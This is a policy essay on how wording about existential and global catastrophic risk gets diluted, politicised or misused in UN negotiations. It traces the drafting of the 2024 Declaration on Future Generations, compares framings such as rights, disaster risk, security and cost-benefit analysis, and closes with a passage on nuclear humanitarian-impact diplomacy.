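# Keeping Long-Term and Existential Risk Language Intact in International Policy Documents

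## What the terms mean and how a UN text is negotiated

In the Declaration on Future Generations, the member states of the United Nations promise to take account of people who do not exist yet. Heads of state and government adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, the first day of the two-day Summit of the Future, as an annex to a longer text, the Pact for the Future. The exact wording of such documents matters to people who worry about human extinction or about damage that will outlast everyone now alive. It also matters to the nearly two hundred governments that negotiate them.

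The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), dated 26 March, said that the "rights" of future generations to thrive in prosperity "must be guaranteed". The *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from the end of May, changed "rights" to "ability". The *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), dated 2 July, changed "ability" to "opportunity" and "guaranteed" to "ensured". The final *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) kept the REV2 wording.

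An advocate who checked only whether the sentence was still there would have missed the change from a right to an opportunity. A right means that somebody owes its holder something, which an opportunity does not. In Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, Surya Deva, the UN special rapporteur on the right to development, found the draft at the time problematic because it "does not use the language of rights".

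### Future generations, existential risk, global catastrophic risk

The adopted Declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This excludes children and young people alive now, but the two groups are easy to confuse because they so often appear together. The Pact covers youth and future generations in a single chapter, and the Declaration includes a paragraph on children and youth as "agents of change". A youth council may be well worth having, but it does not by itself do anything for people who will live in 2150.

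Another oddity is that the definition covers people who "will inherit" the planet. If humanity died out, nobody would inherit it, so on a strict reading extinction would harm no future generation and would only prevent any from existing. Few people would want to rely heavily on that reading, but the Declaration contains neither the word "existential" nor the word "extinction".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, quotes his 2002 definition of a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's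 shorter 2020 definition, "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential". Ord treats extinction and lasting ruin as one idea, and he distinguishes the risk from the existential catastrophe, which is the event itself.

Both definitions rely on the word "potential", which is awkward in a negotiation. Extinction is fairly easy to understand, but saying that humanity has lost its potential requires a view of what humanity could or should become, and governments do not share one. Sundaram and Mani, writing for a UN readership, leave the word out and use "extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide" as their working definition. This misses something that "potential" covers, as one of Bostrom's cases below shows.

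Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of very severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. The threshold for severity is a matter of convention, and it determines which events count. Sundaram and Mani report three thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, the death of 10% of the world's population, and the death of 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. By their figures, the 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million people, about 5.4% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the other two. Covid-19 killed 7 million people, or perhaps as many as 20 million, so it may not meet even the first threshold on deaths alone.

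Sundaram and Mani are not quite consistent about how existential and global catastrophic risks relate. They call existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks, but their working definition limits the wider term to harms from which humanity can recover. Treating existential risks as a subset is more useful because nobody knows beforehand which catastrophes humanity would survive.

The three terms do not always apply to the same cases. A town that buries poison above its only aquifer harms future generations but creates no global risk. The Black Death, which Sundaram and Mani count as having passed the 10% threshold, was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered. Bostrom uses "crunches" for outcomes in which human life continues but humanity can never develop beyond a certain point. These are existential catastrophes by his definition, even if nobody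 dies early. A paragraph about one of these kinds of harm may not address the others, so framing matters. Framing is the choice of words and categories that defines what a problem is, who is harmed and who must act.

### Three ways for wording to go wrong

Dilution is a change that makes a text claim less, commit states to less, or apply to fewer cases. In an invented example, "States will reduce the risk of human extinction" becomes "States recognise the importance of discussing long-term challenges".

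The change from "rights" to "opportunity" is dilution in this sense because the states committed themselves to less, whether or not the change was good. A lawyer might argue that the negotiators corrected a mistake, since people who do not exist cannot hold rights, and that may be right.

Politicisation means treating wording as a stake in another dispute, so that states accept or reject it for reasons unrelated to the risk. For example, an ambassador with no views about extinction might block a paragraph on it until a rival government gives way on sanctions. This can happen even if the paragraph's wording stays the same, and better arguments about extinction will not help, because the ambassador's objection is about sanctions.

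Misuse is the use of adopted wording to justify something its proponents did not intend and would oppose. In another invented case, a government postpones elections for ten years and cites its duty to future generations. The firmer and vaguer the duty, the more actions a government can use it to justify. The usual protection is a safeguard clause, a sentence that rules out a particular reading or use of the text. The published draft of the Pact that went to the Assembly contained something close to one, a statement that every commitment in it is "fully consistent and aligned with international law", including human rights law.

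### From mandate to adoption

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. A negotiation there begins with a mandate, which is an earlier decision to hold it. The mandate for the Pact was the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022), a resolution of 8 September 2022. States decided in it that the summit would adopt a short outcome document "agreed in advance by consensus". This set the terms of the negotiation two years before the summit and more than a year before there was a draft. The Declaration got its mandate a year later. The draft decision, the UN General Assembly's *Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023), provided for a declaration that would be annexed to the Pact only "if intergovernmentally agreed".

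The President of the Assembly then appoints co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, who run the negotiation and draft the text, which is known as "holding the pen". This gives them power because everyone else has to argue for changes to their draft. The mandate called for one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country. Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia co-facilitated the Pact, and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica co-facilitated the Declaration.

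States and other groups then submit written inputs. For the Pact, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on UN talks, counted more than 80 submissions from states and nearly 500 contributions from civil society, academia and business (IISD, 2024). The co-facilitators admitted that they could not include every issue. Some wording predates these inputs. A June 2023 issues paper on the UN website already included the claim that present conduct "will impact future generations exponentially", and the same words appeared in the zero draft of the Declaration nine months later.

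The zero draft is the first full text that the co-facilitators put to states. Its revisions are Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on. The list of letters kept by the United Nations, with IISD's reports, yields this calendar for 2024:

| Step | Pact for the Future | Declaration on Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 26 January | 26 March |
| Rev.1 | 14 May | 31 May |
| Rev.2 | 17 July | 2 July |
| Rev.3, under silence procedure | 27 August | 13 August |
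| Further revision | 13 September | 9 September |
| Adoption | 22 September | 22 September |

Between drafts, delegations go through the text in meetings called readings. For the Pact, they made general comments first, then went through the text chapter by chapter, and then paragraph by paragraph. They also submitted written amendments. For the Declaration, IISD (2024) reported that these were due by 19 April, after which the co-facilitators were to issue a compilation text. A compilation text is a working document that gathers the proposed changes, usually with the name of each proposer.

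Agreed language, meaning wording that states accepted in an earlier text, helps a great deal in the readings because states can be asked to accept it again. The Pact's chapter on development drew heavily on a political declaration from September 2023, and a delegation that objected to a passage taken from it would have had to explain why it had accepted the same words a few months before. New vocabulary lacks this protection, and in July 2024 some delegations wanted explanations of "future-proofing" and "futures literacy", according to a letter from the co-facilitators that the United Nations (2024) published.

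Square brackets mark text that states have not yet agreed on. The last paragraph of the Declaration's zero draft listed four possible follow-up measures with "[and/or]" between them, and states still had to choose among them.

When the co-facilitators think they have a text every delegation can accept, they test it with a silence procedure, in which the draft counts as accepted unless a delegation objects, or "breaks silence", by a set deadline. Brandt and Wallace (2024) put Rev.3 of the Declaration under silence from 13 August until 4 p.m. on 16 August, which gave ministries on other continents only three days to clear a five-page text. Several delegations broke silence, on 20 paragraphs, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). On 9 September the co-facilitators circulated a final revision and acknowledged that several paragraphs still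 lacked consensus, and the outgoing President of the Assembly handed the text to his successor to finish.

The Pact was negotiated in much the same way. Silence was also broken on its third revision. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2024), the next revision was placed under silence on 13 September, nine days before the summit, with a deadline of 16 September.

The Assembly adopted the whole package as resolution 79/1, and the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) is marked "Adopted without vote". After adoption, states may still give explanations of position, which are statements for the record of how they understand the text or which parts they dislike. According to the UN General Assembly's published record of a later plenary meeting, the chair reminded members that they could use the debate to "put on record any further views" on the Pact and its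 annexes. These statements do not change the resolution, but advocates can learn from them which governments will resist the wording next time.

### Why one objector matters

In the UN, consensus means that no state forces a vote. A state can join a consensus without being enthusiastic about the text or agreeing with every line. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) reports that 72% of resolutions in the latest session were adopted without a vote.

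Suppose that 190 states want a sentence in a text and three do not. The 190 can soften the sentence, offer the objectors a concession elsewhere in the text, or give up on consensus and vote. Voting would let them keep the sentence, but the document would no longer have every state's agreement, which is most of the value of a summit declaration. So they usually soften the sentence or offer a concession. Softening is dilution, and offering concessions encourages politicisation, because a state that can gain a concession by objecting has a reason to object to things it does not mind.

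An objector's leverage depends on who needs the text more. In January 2024, Singapore's delegate, speaking for a group of small states, said that "failure is not an option" at the September summit (Global Policy Watch, *2024 Summit of the Future*, 2024). The statement was understandable, but it was a weak bargaining position, and such a position gets weaker as a fixed summit date approaches.

This leverage is limited because a state that blocks alone loses goodwill, and the majority can always proceed despite its objections. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that a handful of states, including Russia, proposed a last-minute amendment at the summit, and that the Assembly decided not to act on it.

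### Where the words stand, and which verb comes first

A resolution is "essentially one long sentence", according to United Nations guidelines (2017). Its subject is the General Assembly. The preamble, or opening paragraphs, states concerns and principles but does not order action. In a summit document such as the Pact, the opening part is called the chapeau. In the operative paragraphs that follow, states decide, request or commit to something.

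According to a drafting handout for student delegates at Valdosta State University, "some lack of precision" is tolerable in a preamble. Diplomats can accept vague wording there because a preamble doesn't require anyone to act. A phrase is therefore easiest to get accepted in the preamble but has little effect if it stays there, although it can at least serve as agreed language later.

The Declaration follows this division only loosely. Its definition of future generations is in the preamble, and the sentence about the opportunity to thrive is in a middle part, the guiding principles. The commitments come next, under the words "we hereby pledge to". They sound operative, but most have no date and assign no task to a particular body. States schedule a follow-up only in the last paragraph, which provides for a high-level meeting to review implementation during the Assembly's eighty-third session,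 which opens in September 2028, accompanied by a report from the Secretary-General.

Much of the strength of an operative paragraph depends on its first verb. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* lists 34 common ones alphabetically, so any ranking of them comes from usage rather than a rule. Usage is fairly clear about how four of them rank.

"Decide" is the strongest verb, used when the Assembly settles something within its own power, such as the date of a summit. "Request" gives a task to someone who normally has to carry it out, typically the Secretary-General. "Encourage" expresses a wish and leaves the recipient free to choose whether to act. The 2022 resolution, for example, encouraged governments to send their presidents and prime ministers. "Take note" acknowledges that something exists without implying approval.

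The wording on a UN special envoy for future generations moved across most of this scale. In the zero draft, states would "encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one, and in Rev.2 they would "request" it. In the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they only "take note of" his proposal to appoint one, without asking him to go ahead or telling him not to. States adopted this last wording.

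An advocate has to read the verb together with who must act, by when, and who pays, because the verb alone can mislead. In the first operative paragraph of the 2022 resolution, the Assembly "decides" that the summit "has an important role to play". "Decides" is the strongest verb available, but the clause requires no one to act. Elsewhere in the same resolution, the Assembly "requests" support from the Secretary-General "within existing resources", which means without new money.

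### Declarations and treaties

None of this binds states in law. General Assembly resolutions "are considered recommendations", according to drafting guidelines from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, and the title "declaration" does not change that. A declaration can still cover all 193 members at once, while a treaty binds only the states that join it, according to AMUN (2024), a handbook for simulated UN conferences. Egypt's delegate was referring to this difference when he said the Pact's zero draft seemed like "a letter of intent rather than a form of contract" and asked for more binding language in places.

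The document cannot bind governments, but its wording still matters. The Assembly controls its own calendar, so the review meeting it decided on should take place. The Secretary-General is accountable for the reports the Assembly requests, and later negotiators will quote the text back at one another. Several governments broke silence on 20 paragraphs, so they clearly think something is at stake.

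### Who takes part

States propose, object to and adopt the text, many of them through groups. The largest is the Group of 77, a coalition of well over a hundred developing countries that often negotiates together with China. The European Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also speak as groups. Other states come together for a particular occasion. Pakistan spoke on the Pact for itself and sixteen others, including China, Egypt, Iran and Russia, and Egypt then spoke again for itself.

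A phrase carries more weight when a group of states backs it, but the group's position is slow to change because its members have to agree among themselves before they can agree with anyone else. Groups also see their language dropped or weakened, as advocates complain. Pakistan's delegate told the co-facilitators that many of his group's positions "have been overlooked, diluted, or have been presented only superficially".

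The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General, has no vote, but it can propose ideas and publish documents. The Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* proposed a Declaration on Future Generations to states, and his office followed it with policy briefs, including one on future generations.

Civil society organisations have less access and cannot propose amendments. IISD reported that all the readings of the Pact were closed, and that outside groups got a virtual consultation on 21 February and the chance to send written comments. Organisations with UN consultative status were invited to the summit. For the others, the Assembly's President drew up a list to which any state could object, and the Assembly made the final decision.

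In its *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations*, Peace Child International asked to change "on" future generations to "for" in the title, so that the text would read as a promise. The title kept "on". An organisation needs a government willing to request even a change this small.

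## Choosing how to describe the risk

An organisation has to decide what to call the danger before it looks for a government to propose its wording. At the United Nations, a threat to human survival has usually meant nuclear war. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 mentions of existential risks in UN Digital Library documents. Of these, 67 were about nuclear war, leaving 30 for all other risks, from AI to supervolcanoes.

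Their count predates the Summit of the Future, and the vocabulary has appeared in several UN publications since. Toby Ord's *Existential risks to humanity* (2020) appeared in that year's UN Human Development Report. The UN's disaster risk office published a briefing note on catastrophic and existential hazards in 2023, and it co-commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani. But officials and outside experts wrote all of these, whereas the Declaration on Future Generations, which states negotiated, does not use the term.

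An advocate can push for a new term such as "existential risk", or express the same concern in words governments already use, such as rights, needs, disasters, security or cost. The choice affects what states commit to, who will support the text, and how negotiators are likely to weaken it.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

A state that agrees to reduce existential risk commits itself to preventing an outcome, whatever the cause. This is the term's main attraction, because governments otherwise deal with each hazard separately. Sundaram and Mani describe one convention for biological weapons, another set of rules for outbreaks, a third for nuclear materials, and significant gaps around AI. They add that the bodies in charge may not realise that a hazard in their remit could become a global catastrophe. But no ministry is responsible for an outcome, so a government can accept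 the wording without changing what any ministry does.

The term's supporters are mostly researchers, concentrated in a few countries. Sundaram and Mani attribute 64.8% of the English-language literature to authors in the United States and Britain, and 1.1% to authors in Africa. Their appendix lists centres at Kyoto and Peking universities, so their claim that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks is a little too strong. A delegate from a developing country could still reasonably ask who chose the term.

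Some of the resistance comes from people who are very worried about catastrophe. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, points out that "existential" can refer to the survival of a person, a community, a nation or the whole species. Many Indigenous groups have already lived through mass death and the destruction of their culture, and a definition that starts at the species ignores this history. When a low-lying island state calls the rising sea an existential threat, it means that the state itself could disappear. This ambiguity may help at first, because each delegation can interpret the term to cover the threat it fears. But it also allows a government to call a hostile neighbour an existential threat and cite the same paragraph.

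The narrow meaning causes a different dispute, because climate change may not qualify. As ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Ord finds it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could cause extinction directly. McLaughlin is sceptical of such confidence because there is little research on warming that extreme, and because climate change could do the most harm indirectly, through war, disease or the failure of several systems at once. Delegations that see climate change as the main threat to their future are unlikely to welcome a term that might not cover it.

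The term "global catastrophic risk" avoids most of this argument. A state that accepts it commits itself to planning for events much worse than Covid-19, without having to agree on whether humanity would survive them. The United States put the term into law with its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which, according to Sundaram and Mani, requires national disaster planning to cover risks that could bring "significant harm to human civilization". They find it unclear how Congress chose the hazards listed in the act. The quoted phrase also has no numerical threshold, so a government can interpret the term narrowly enough that its existing planning already satisfies it.

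A threshold would not settle every case. In *Global existential risks* (2023), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, concedes that the line between existential and catastrophic threats is "clearer in theory than in practice". An advocate could write "global catastrophic risks, including risks of human extinction". If negotiators delete the second half, the first half still covers extinction as long as the document treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. It no longer does if the document limits catastrophic risks to those from which humanity can recover, as Sundaram and Mani's working definition does.

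Even "global catastrophic risk", the milder term, can sound extreme. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. One thought talk of it "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years he could tell a four-star general what he worked on without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". The paper presents these as opposing views of the term, but the second man was also admitting that it put people off at the time.

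The high stakes also make this language easier to misuse. As Nathan and Hyams note, Nick Bostrom has argued that unknown dangers from new technology are a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance of citizens. A government could use that argument to justify the surveillance without supporting a world government.

### Rights, needs and interests

Recognising that future generations have rights would commit a state more firmly than any other option here. The state would owe them something, and somebody could try to hold it to account on their behalf. Human rights lawyers tend to favour this option for that reason, while governments that fear new claims resist it. Negotiators can weaken the wording by replacing a single noun, as they did with the Declaration in 2024.

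Rights wording also has the same weakness as the Declaration's definition of future generations, because extinction would leave no later people whose rights could be violated. An advocate mainly concerned about extinction would therefore need a separate sentence about it, even if the rights wording stayed in the text.

Needs and interests are easier to accept because a state only promises to consider them. Some governments have created, or considered creating, commissioners for future generations whose job is to make lawmakers look at the long-term effects of bills. Day takes roughly this approach in *The Summit of the Future* (2024), a note for the United Nations University. He observes that governments answer to voters and that future people will need many of the same things as people today. He relies on a claim he calls uncontroversial, that it would be very bad to end humanity or to make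 future lives miserable. He avoids arguing from the trillions who might one day live, because concern for so many could "swamp" the needs of the present.

This is sensible for an audience that includes governments with hungry citizens. Longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time, has ethical critics whom a hostile delegation could quote. But Day's caution makes future interests one consideration among many. "Protect the interests of future generations" can become "take into account the needs of present and future generations", and a government can meet that standard by adding a paragraph to an impact assessment. Claims to speak for the interests of people who do not exist are also hard to check.

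### Disaster risk reduction

Most governments already have officials who assess hazards, issue warnings and prepare for emergencies. Describing extreme risks as disasters means asking a state to extend that work to larger events. The UN's disaster risk office supports this approach, and few delegations would oppose it in principle. The first difficulty is funding. A health official told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks the treasury to fund "preparedness", the treasury asks what that means, and there is no standard definition to give it.

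Wording about disasters usually loses its reference to scale. For example, "prepare for the worst disasters" becomes "strengthen preparedness", and officials then plan for familiar floods. National risk assessments have traditionally overlooked global catastrophic risks, according to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*.

An advocate can counter this by describing how a disaster would become global. Sundaram and Mani recommend this over definitions by death toll because it shows where to intervene. They summarise a scheme for describing a risk by which critical system would fail, how the damage would spread, and why prevention would not work. In the case of a large asteroid, dust would block sunlight and disrupt the food supply, the dust would spread over a wide area, and nothing is available to deflect the asteroid. Each part of the description suggests something a state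 could agree to do, such as testing deflection or storing food.

Asteroids are also the best example of the approach working. After a UN committee made recommendations in 2013, space agencies and observatories set up one network to track dangerous objects and another group to plan missions against them. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024, and a month later their estimate of its chance of hitting Earth passed the agreed threshold of 1%. The network met, shared information with governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. It helped that no country causes the risk and no industry profits from it, but the arrangement also included a numerical threshold, a responsible body and a task, which many declarations lack.

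Human health is a less encouraging case. The International Health Regulations legally require states to build their capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. Sundaram and Mani cite a review that found many countries applied them only in part, did not know them well enough, or deliberately ignored them. Disaster officials also have limited authority. They can stockpile masks but usually cannot order a laboratory to stop an experiment or an army to take its missiles off alert.

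### International security

Security wording gets the attention of presidents and defence ministries. A state that accepts it agrees that it must defend against the danger, ahead of other goals if necessary. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposes a version of security policy to protect humankind from human-caused threats that could lead to anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction.

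Sears offers this as an alternative to existing security policy, which mainly protects states. That policy is poorly suited to a threat to everyone because no state has a special duty to deal with it. Day describes the resulting free-rider problem, in which each government has a reason to wait for others to pay because everyone benefits from human survival. Similarly, one of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that in a crisis, the first political obligation of a country producing vaccines or other goods is to its own citizens.

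With nuclear weapons, protecting the state can conflict with protecting humanity. A nuclear-armed government deters its enemies by maintaining some chance that it would use its weapons, and that chance is the danger to humankind. The governments that Sears's approach would constrain most therefore include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto the Council's decisions.

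Selective enforcement has weakened security commitments. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five permanent members of the Security Council to disarm and other members of the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Sundaram and Mani report that the Security Council has enforced only the second commitment. Frustration with this order has led other states to argue about nuclear weapons in humanitarian rather than security terms.

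Security wording is also easy to politicise. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council in the convention's history. A consultative meeting reached no consensus, and the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution, largely for lack of evidence. A clause about threats to all humanity would give governments another way to make such accusations.

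### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, a government puts a money value on what a policy would achieve and compares it with the cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should base catastrophe policy on this method and give longtermism only a supporting role. They object that the usual longtermist argument relies on the premise, which many people reject, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They also object that a government that accepted the argument would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove it.

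The worked example uses American figures and counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people. It takes Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. An American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

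They then price a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The parts add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, and they allow $400 billion. They suppose that the package lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
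2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

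The package passes a cost-benefit test, with $646 billion in benefits and $400 billion in costs. About $517 billion of the benefits go to Americans alive in 2025, so the package passes even if the test counts only benefits to them.

Ord's disputed percentages matter less here than they seem to, because they make a 0.1-point reduction in risk plausible but only the reduction enters the final calculation. No data can confirm that reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who halves the 0.1-point estimate can reject the package. They consider 0.5 points more realistic. With that figure, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20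 times the cost.

The pandemic measures have firmer support. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. A finance ministry can accept this reasoning without taking a view on extinction.

The strongest reply is that if extinction is terrible mainly because of the lost future, the method leaves out most of what is at stake. In this calculation, an event that kills all 9 billion people is only 1.8 times as bad as one that kills 5 billion, although the first also prevents every later generation from existing. Discounting at 7% a year then removes most of the remaining value, because a life saved a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved today.

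Shulman and Thornley accept that there is a gap but think it is small in practice. Many of the best measures against extinction also save enough living people to pass the test, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. In their example, either of two safeguards alone would cut a 1% risk to 0.5%, but adding the second to the first would cut it by only another 0.25 percentage points. For measures that mostly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, they would count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

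This argument is persuasive while governments spend so little that cheap, effective measures remain undone. It would weaken as spending rose, and it doesn't establish what a declaration should say about why extinction matters. An advocate could reasonably use it to get a budget and still want a sentence about the future in the preamble.

A state that adopts the approach commits itself to funding whatever passes the test. Finance officials and regulators are its natural supporters, and US agencies have had to analyse major regulations this way since the Reagan administration. The approach may be less persuasive in the General Assembly. Values based on willingness to pay will be lower where people have less money, and poorer states could fairly object to a text that priced their citizens' lives below others. The figures also provide a good argument for cooperation. On the cautious figures,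 a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost too much for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all benefit.

Governments can weaken a cost-benefit commitment without changing its text by choosing a higher discount rate or a lower probability. Probability estimates can differ widely. Sundaram and Mani give the example of volcanic risk this century, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 and a paper Mani co-wrote puts at 1 in 6. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Ord estimates the chance of permanent ruin and the other figure is for eruptions that could threaten civilisation. A treasury looking for savings may use the smaller number.

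### How people respond to talk of extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share the longtermists' premise. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Someone thinking mainly about the victims will choose the first difference, while someone thinking about the lost future will choose the second. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

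The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterilisation, so that people would think less about immediate suffering. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. The last described a future without war, crime or depression for the survivors. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

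| Version | British sample (1,251) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not used |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not used |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases over the plain question were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US sample. The reminder matters most to an advocate because it roughly doubled the share in both general samples and a short version could go in a preamble. The last version had a larger effect, but no delegation will sign a text that promises an end to depression.

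In a smaller study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% considered human extinction bad. More than a fifth did not, so Day's claim is not quite as "uncontroversial" as it looks. Yet participants averaged 6.01 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. People can evidently want to prevent extinction without thinking it uniquely bad, which supports Shulman and Thornley's advice to argue from the deaths of people alive now.

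These results apply only weakly to diplomats, because participants gave their private moral judgement and were not asked to approve a text. Diplomats may find extinction uniquely bad and still have instructions to delete the sentence about it. Public opinion can affect those instructions, but only slowly and through their government. A more recent study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, warns that people may not accept policies against extinction if their beliefs differ from those of experts.

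Nathan and Hyams interviewed people closer to the right audience, but they found their 16 participants through personal contacts and did not test any wording on them. Several participants thought that language mattered most before governments had taken positions. One said he had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent significant money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it. An advocate may achieve more by reaching the right official at the right time than by finding wording that doubles a survey result.

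### The options compared

The table rates each option on precision, acceptability and resistance to misuse. Wording is precise if two governments would usually agree on what it covers, acceptable if states would probably sign a document that uses it, and resistant to misuse if a government would struggle to cite it for an unrelated purpose. The ratings are judgements, and a good definition or safeguard clause could improve several of them.

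Disaster risk reduction wording does best overall, but it is also the most likely to end up omitting extinction. A reasonable draft would therefore name global catastrophic risks, including extinction, in the preamble and use disaster wording for the tasks in the operative paragraphs. Drafters can leave the cost-benefit figures out of the text and give them to finance ministries.

| Option | Precision | Acceptability to states | Resistance to misuse |
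|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | High if the text defines it, otherwise low | Low: it sounds extreme and leaves climate change in dispute | Low: a government can apply it to its own enemies |
| Global catastrophic risk | Medium: it needs a threshold | Medium: US law uses it, but it can still alarm officials | Medium: a threshold limits what counts |
| Rights of future generations | Medium: it is clear that something is owed, but not what | Low: states removed the word in 2024 | Medium: a government could set these rights against those of living people |
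| Needs and interests | Low | High | Low: nobody can check who speaks for future people |
| Disaster risk reduction | High with a trigger and a task, otherwise medium | High | High for plans and warnings, lower for emergency powers |
| International security | Medium: it depends on whose security the text protects | Low among nuclear-armed states | Low: it invites accusations and exceptional measures |
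| Cost-benefit analysis | High in method, low in its estimates of risk | Medium: finance officials know it, but poorer states may object | Medium: officials can change the inputs |

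## Choosing where to negotiate: consensus, vote or expert approval

For an advocate choosing a forum, the most important thing is how it makes decisions. In a consensus forum, a government whose conduct has to change can weaken the wording before accepting it, but other states can hold it to the wording that remains. Where states can vote, a majority can keep the wording strong, but the governments that matter most may vote against it or not attend. In a few bodies, experts write a text and governments approve it. Governments can delete findings they dislike, but they cannot make the experts endorse a claim that the evidence does not support.

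Nuclear weapons allow a comparison of consensus with voting, because states have tried both with almost the same words.

### How a phrase became a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, including the five nuclear-armed states that promised in it to pursue disarmament. The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. In 2010 they agreed on one, in which they expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The campaign bulletin that carried Acheson's *Thinking beyond the NPT review process* (2010) called this wording "an advance".

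The word "any" mattered because "any use" includes one bomb on one city, whereas the treaty's 1968 preamble warns of the devastation of "a nuclear war". The humanitarian approach also gave governments without nuclear weapons a stronger claim to be heard because, although they have little say over another country's deterrent, fallout can cross their borders.

Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on these consequences. *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) puts attendance at 127 states in Oslo in March 2013, 146 in Nayarit in February 2014 and 158 in Vienna that December. Each host published a chair's summary without needing the other governments' approval. The Oslo summary was mostly factual, and its main finding was that no state or international body was likely to cope with the emergency after a nuclear explosion. The Mexican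 chair went much further in Nayarit, calling for a legally binding instrument and describing the conference as "a point of no return". The Vienna summary added that a detonation "could even threaten the survival of humankind".

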